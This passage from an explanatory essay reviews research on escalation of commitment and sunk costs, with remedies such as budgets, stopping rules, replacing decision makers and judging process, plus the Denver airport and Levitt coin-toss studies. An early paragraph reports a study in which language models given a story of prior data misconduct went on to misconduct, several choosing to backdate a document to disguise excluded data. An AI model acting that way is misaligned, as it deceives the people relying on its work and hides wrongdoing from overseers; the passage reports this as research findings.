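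Naming the experiment made little difference to the sunk-cost results. Mentioning past spending changed the model's willingness to continue by less than two percentage points in every version, compared with about 35 points in the human studies Bose uses for comparison. But the model was told in the stories that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, so it had little to judge. Bose also cites a study of eight models that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

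*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to an agent's ordinary work. The models searched a small collection of invented documents to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. Some started with a record of ten search steps that followed the wrong people towards the wrong organisation, while others started with an equally long record of unrelated searches. The researchers then checked whether the models' own searches switched to a productive line of enquiry.

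Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the unrelated searches. The drop was 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Qwen3-Next, it was 63.5 points, from 87% to 23.5%. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop.

Describing the earlier work as the model's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference, which counts against self-justification as the explanation. The dead end may simply have contained leads that seemed relevant to the question, such as the event's organising committee, while the unrelated searches contained no candidate answers. Following those leads for a while could be sensible, since the record contained no explicit statement that they led nowhere. The record also used none of the model's search budget. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep following a failed line of work, but not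 that it was trying to make up for resources already spent.

Models also vary widely in how long they stick with a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while others persisted far more or far less. A result from o4-mini or any other single model is therefore weak evidence about other models.

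Earlier rule-breaking may also affect what a model does next. *History Anchors* (2026) gave 17 models a story about a graduate student who had been discarding inconvenient survey responses and whose adviser now asked for the raw data. In the "clean" version, 16 models handed it over despite the student's earlier conduct. In the "consistency" version, 13 switched to misconduct. Nine of those, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose the worst option, backdating a document to make the exclusions look planned, while some smaller models handed over the data. This suggests that, in some conditions, an agent with a record of cheating may go on to do something worse, though it is not escalation after failure because the models had not missed a target.

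## Rules and arrangements that stop escalation

Organisations can limit further attempts, as the researchers did for Qwen. Organisations can also change who decides, how they judge managers or how they present the choice. Each remedy addresses a different cause of escalation, and most have side effects.

### Budgets can stop good projects too

The simplest limit is a budget. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that people set mental budgets for different kinds of expense and track their spending against them. In several demonstrations, including a laboratory study with real money, people responded to sunk costs by investing too little. They stopped because they had used up the budget, even though continuing would have been profitable.

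The research team could make this mistake with its unfinished apparatus, which needed only another £10,000 to be worth £40,000. A strict budget of £90,000 would prevent the team from finishing it, and the team would miss out on a net gain of £30,000.

If Heath is right, past spending can lead people either to keep spending or to stop. They should overspend mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track their spending. Heath and Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, found similar behaviour among consumers. Someone who has used up this month's entertainment money may turn down a concert and then spend the same amount on clothes she wants less. The effect was larger for purchases highly typical of their category, which suggests that people were counting them against a budget.

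A budget caps the damage from a bad project. But it covers only what the team spends, so reaching the cap doesn't show whether the project is failing or nearly finished.

### Writing a stopping rule

A stopping rule can include evidence about whether the project is working. "We'll stop if progress is disappointing" is too vague, because a team that wants to continue can always find some progress. A better rule names a date, a measure and a person:

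*If the new method has not averaged 90 on three practice tests by 30 June, Priya, who runs another laboratory and did not choose the method, will end the work on it.*

The date prevents the team from waiting for one more result. The measure defines failure, and fixing the number of tests stops the team from repeating them until one succeeds by chance. In the software-marketing experiment by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), people who began with clear feedback did not escalate when results turned bad, so agreeing on a clear measure early may help. Naming Priya gives the decision to someone with no earlier choice to defend, and keeps everyone from assuming a colleague will deal with it.

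Ideally, the date and score should match the point at which another attempt is no longer expected to be worth making. If the team learns something that makes the rule wrong, such as a fault in the practice tests, it could let Priya change the rule in writing before anyone sees the June scores. After a miss, she should change it only for reasons that would have justified a different rule at the start.

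Studies differ on how well rules work when people set them for themselves. Simonson and Staw (1992) asked some decision makers to set minimum targets and to change policy if they missed them. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, reports that this reduced escalation more than any other technique they tested. Boulding and colleagues (1997) studied decisions about failing new products. According to Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, the most effective procedures in that study included a predetermined rule and giving the later decision to someone else, but not a rule that managers set for themselves.

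The difference could come from the tasks or the participants. But managers who write their own rule can make it lenient, and they may reinterpret it later. It is safer to have someone outside the project agree to the rule before work starts.

Boulding and colleagues also found that better information alone did not reduce escalation, because managers distorted it to justify continuing. Pala and colleagues had more success with information. Students in their study invested an average of about €760,000 out of a possible €1 million in a supermarket's discount strategy, then learned that it was doing badly. Those who received no help invested another €624,000 on average, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important factors and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another.

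The overall difference in investment narrowly missed statistical significance, and the diagram did not clearly work better than the list. These students had also only just adopted the strategy. A manager who has defended a product for years may have more reason to explain bad news away.

### New managers and bad loans

Replacing the decision maker removes the need to defend an earlier choice. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested this with nine years of data from 132 California banks. When a borrower seems unlikely to repay, a bank can set aside money for the loss, called a provision. When the bank gives up on the loan, it writes the loan off. Both involve admitting that the loan was a mistake or has gone wrong.

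Turnover among senior executives predicted provisions and write-offs, but provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover. This counts against the possibility that banks were dismissing executives after they admitted losses. The finding is also better evidence about organisations than an experiment that gives students a story, because the banks had real money at stake.

But new executives may have reasons of their own to declare losses. They can blame old loans on their predecessors, and a bad first year makes later years look better. Banks also don't replace executives at random. A board that wants to deal with its bad loans might hire someone for that purpose, in which case the board's change of mind would explain both the hiring and the declared losses.

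In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left on reaching retirement age, so the banks' performance did not determine the timing. The new chief executives again set aside more for bad loans, and they also reduced lending. Share prices then fell.

The researchers say "ever-greening", or lending more to weak borrowers to hide their problems, can't explain these results. The fall in share prices could mean investors had learned how bad the loans were, or that they thought the new chief executives were cutting too much. So a new chief executive can cause a bank to recognise more losses without improving its decisions.

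Banks can also intervene before an executive leaves. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined a bank's commercial lending decisions and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation. However, some lenders resisted downgrading risky borrowers when a downgrade would bring intervention from the bank, and increased their commitment to those borrowers. The paper calls this intervention avoidance.

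Because a worse rating brought in a supervisor, lenders who wanted to keep control of a loan had a reason to hide the shortfall by avoiding that rating. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical essay, treats the overall result as an improvement despite the evasion. The bank could reduce evasion by having someone else rate the borrowers or by intervening automatically after a missed payment, although a lender could sometimes prevent a missed payment by lending the borrower more.

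An experiment with working managers gave weaker support for changing the decision maker. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, gave 123 employees of an engineering firm a story based on the firm's own procedures. In the story, they had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 allocation trying to win a client who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could keep the remaining $40,000 or spend it for a 20% chance of earning back the full $100,000. Spending it would therefore return an average of $20,000.

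Half the participants read that they had authorised the original spending, and the other half read that a predecessor had. The results gave only "conditional support" to the idea that escalation falls when a different person makes the later decision. But participants only imagined making the first decision, which may be a weak substitute for having made it.

Handovers also have drawbacks. A new manager has to learn the project and may cancel something valuable because she doesn't understand it. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that outside oversight and divided responsibility require substantial resources and have other adverse effects. An organisation might reasonably reserve these measures for its largest projects.

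### Judging the decision instead of the result

An organisation can also keep the same manager in charge and change what it rewards. A manager judged only by results has little reason to stop a failing project, because stopping makes the failure final. If her bosses judge how she makes the decision, she can earn credit for stopping at the right time.

Simonson and Staw compared six techniques. The table follows Pala and colleagues' description of the study.

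| What the researchers did | Among the three that clearly reduced further investment? |
|---|---|
| Asked for a detailed list of each option's advantages and disadvantages | No |
| Asked for minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed | Yes |
| Made a bad outcome less threatening | Yes |
| Told people that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No |
| Told people that others would judge how they made the decision | Yes |
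| Told people that others would judge how well their first investment turned out | No |

Pala and colleagues report that judging people by the outcome of their first investment increased their commitment. The contrast with judging them by their process suggests that they were partly trying to protect their reputations. Listing pros and cons may have failed because people who want to continue can come up with many reasons to do so.

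Accountability can still lead to escalation. *Choice, Accountability, and Effortful Processing in Escalation Situations* followed people through repeated decisions after bad news. Those who had chosen the course of action and were also accountable for it escalated in the later stages. An experiment that measures only one decision after a failure could miss this. Like the students who rated the heart surgeon, organisations may also find it hard to judge a process without being influenced by the result.

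Dunegan and colleagues tested whether making failure less threatening would reduce escalation. They told some managers that the original decision had shown good judgement and others that it had shown poor judgement. Contrary to the prediction, the reassured managers did not escalate less. But the experiment also told the reassured managers that they could "save" $40,000 by stopping, and the others that they would have to "accept a loss" of $60,000, so it can't separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of wording.

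Reassurance from a researcher may also mean little to a manager who has seen colleagues lose their jobs. Meyer describes a more concrete reassurance, in which a manager whose project fails keeps her job but is not allowed to run larger projects for a while. This gives her less to fear from admitting failure, though it could also make her less careful about which projects she starts.

### Whether continuing counts as doing something

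After a failure, people often feel that they should do something, so whether they stop can depend on whether stopping or continuing looks like action. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, tested this with a version of Arkes and Blumer's story about a plane that radar can't detect. The project had used half its $10 million budget when a competitor launched a better product.

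In one version, the project would end unless the participant authorised more money. In the other, the whole budget had already been approved and the project would continue unless the participant stopped it. Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Continuing is the action | Stopping is the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 82 students in Hong Kong | 57 | 40 |
| 2: Americans recruited online | 54 | 45 |
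| 3: Americans recruited online | 50 | 39 |
| 4: students in Hong Kong, first answer | 54 | 47 |
| 4: the same students after imagining success and failure | 54 | 44 |

In every comparison, people were more willing to continue when continuing was the action, although the differences in experiment 2 and in the first answers of experiment 4 were not statistically significant. The combined effect was 0.37 standard deviations, based on the second answers from experiment 4, which showed a larger difference than the first. All four experiments used the same story, so the effect may not carry over to other decisions.

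A manager could use this finding by describing a decision to stop as an action, such as moving staff to a better project. But the finding is a problem for budgets that expire unless someone renews them, because continuing then requires an action, which could make renewal more attractive. However, Feldman and Wong made everyone face the choice. In a busy organisation, many projects continue because nobody reviews them, and an expiring budget would stop those.

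### How Denver airport withdrew from its baggage system

Denver's new international airport was supposed to open in 1993 with an automated system that would carry luggage on thousands of small carts. The system did not work reliably, and the city repeatedly postponed the opening. At a public demonstration in 1994, reporters watched the machinery damage bags and scatter clothes.

Montealegre and Keil (2000), in *De-escalating Information Technology Projects*, describe the city's withdrawal in four stages:

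1. Officials recognised that there was a serious problem.
2. They re-examined the existing plan, with help from an outside consultancy.
3. They looked for an alternative.
4. They carried out an exit plan.

The alternative was a conventional backup system of tugs and baggage carts, which cost about $50 million. The delay was costing the city roughly $1 million a day, so the backup would pay for itself if it let the airport open two months earlier. The airport opened in February 1995, using a reduced version of the automated system for only part of its traffic.

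Denver changed course without a change of leader, since the same mayor was in office when the city ordered the airport-wide system and when it chose the backup. A visible daily cost, independent advice and a workable alternative may have been enough, and keeping part of the original system probably made the change easier to accept. But one case can't show which of these mattered most. The city also withdrew only after a long delay, so its example is more useful for deciding how to leave a failing project than for deciding when to leave.

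### Whether people usually quit too late

These remedies are useful only if people would otherwise continue for too long. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that there is little evidence that sunk-cost behaviour causes serious problems for individuals. It might even help them learn by making them finish things, since someone who always switches to the most promising new project may never complete one. The essay presents the examples from large organisations as more convincing, but suggests that competition and politics explain many of them.

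*Heads or Tails* (2021), by the economist Steven Levitt, tested whether people are too reluctant to make major changes. Levitt invited people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, to toss a virtual coin on a website. More than 20,000 people did so. One side of the coin meant making the change and the other meant keeping things as they were. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

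People who make a change may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether changing made them happier. Levitt instead compared people whom the coin had told to change with people whom it had told to stay. The toss was random, and it influenced what people did. If it affected happiness only by influencing their decisions, then

effect of changing = difference in average happiness / difference in the share who changed

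If the instruction to change raised the share of people who changed by 10 percentage points and average happiness by 0.1 points, changing would have added an average of one point of happiness for the people whose decision depended on the coin.

For important decisions, people told to change were happier six months later than those told to stay. If people decided well, those who were truly undecided should do about equally well either way, so Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes.

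Levitt's participants had volunteered and were undecided enough to use a coin toss, so the result provides little evidence about people who are determined to continue or who have already quit too soon. Participants also reported their own happiness, and both those who leave a job and those who stay have a reason to believe they chose well. People who were pleased with a change may also have been more likely to answer the later surveys. He also surveyed friends or relatives of some participants, but they may have relied on what the participants had told them.

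Many of the changes weren't responses to failure either. The study gives undecided people some reason to favour a change, but it doesn't show that managers, governments or researchers generally abandon failing projects too late.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that works for one cause of escalation can do nothing about another.

| Cause | What might help | What would probably not help |
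|---|---|---|
| A large reward for just reaching a threshold | Rewarding partial success | A budget limit alone |
| The need to defend an earlier choice | A different decision maker | More information for the original one |
| Fear of dismissal after admitting failure | Job protection for managers who report it | A new manager under the same threat |
| Cutting maintenance to meet a target | Protected time for maintenance | A stricter target |
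| A rival's next bid | A limit that binds both sides | A new manager on one side |

Suppose a funder caps the research team's spending at £50,000, enough for one attempt. The cap prevents a second attempt, but if the team still needs to score 100 to get any money, the risky method remains its best chance on the first. The cap could also make cheating more tempting, because it costs little. If the funder instead paid for each point scored, the team would no longer have that reason to gamble.

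A new manager wouldn't help in the dollar auction. Suppose Alice has bid $1.05, Bob has bid $1.10 and Carol takes over Alice's position. Carol has no earlier bids to justify, but she has as much reason to bid again as Alice had, and Bob will then have as much reason to outbid her. A budget limit on Carol alone would cap her loss, but it could also encourage Bob to outlast her. To keep both losses small, each bidder would need a binding limit that the other knew about, much as rivals in a dangerous race would need to slow down together.
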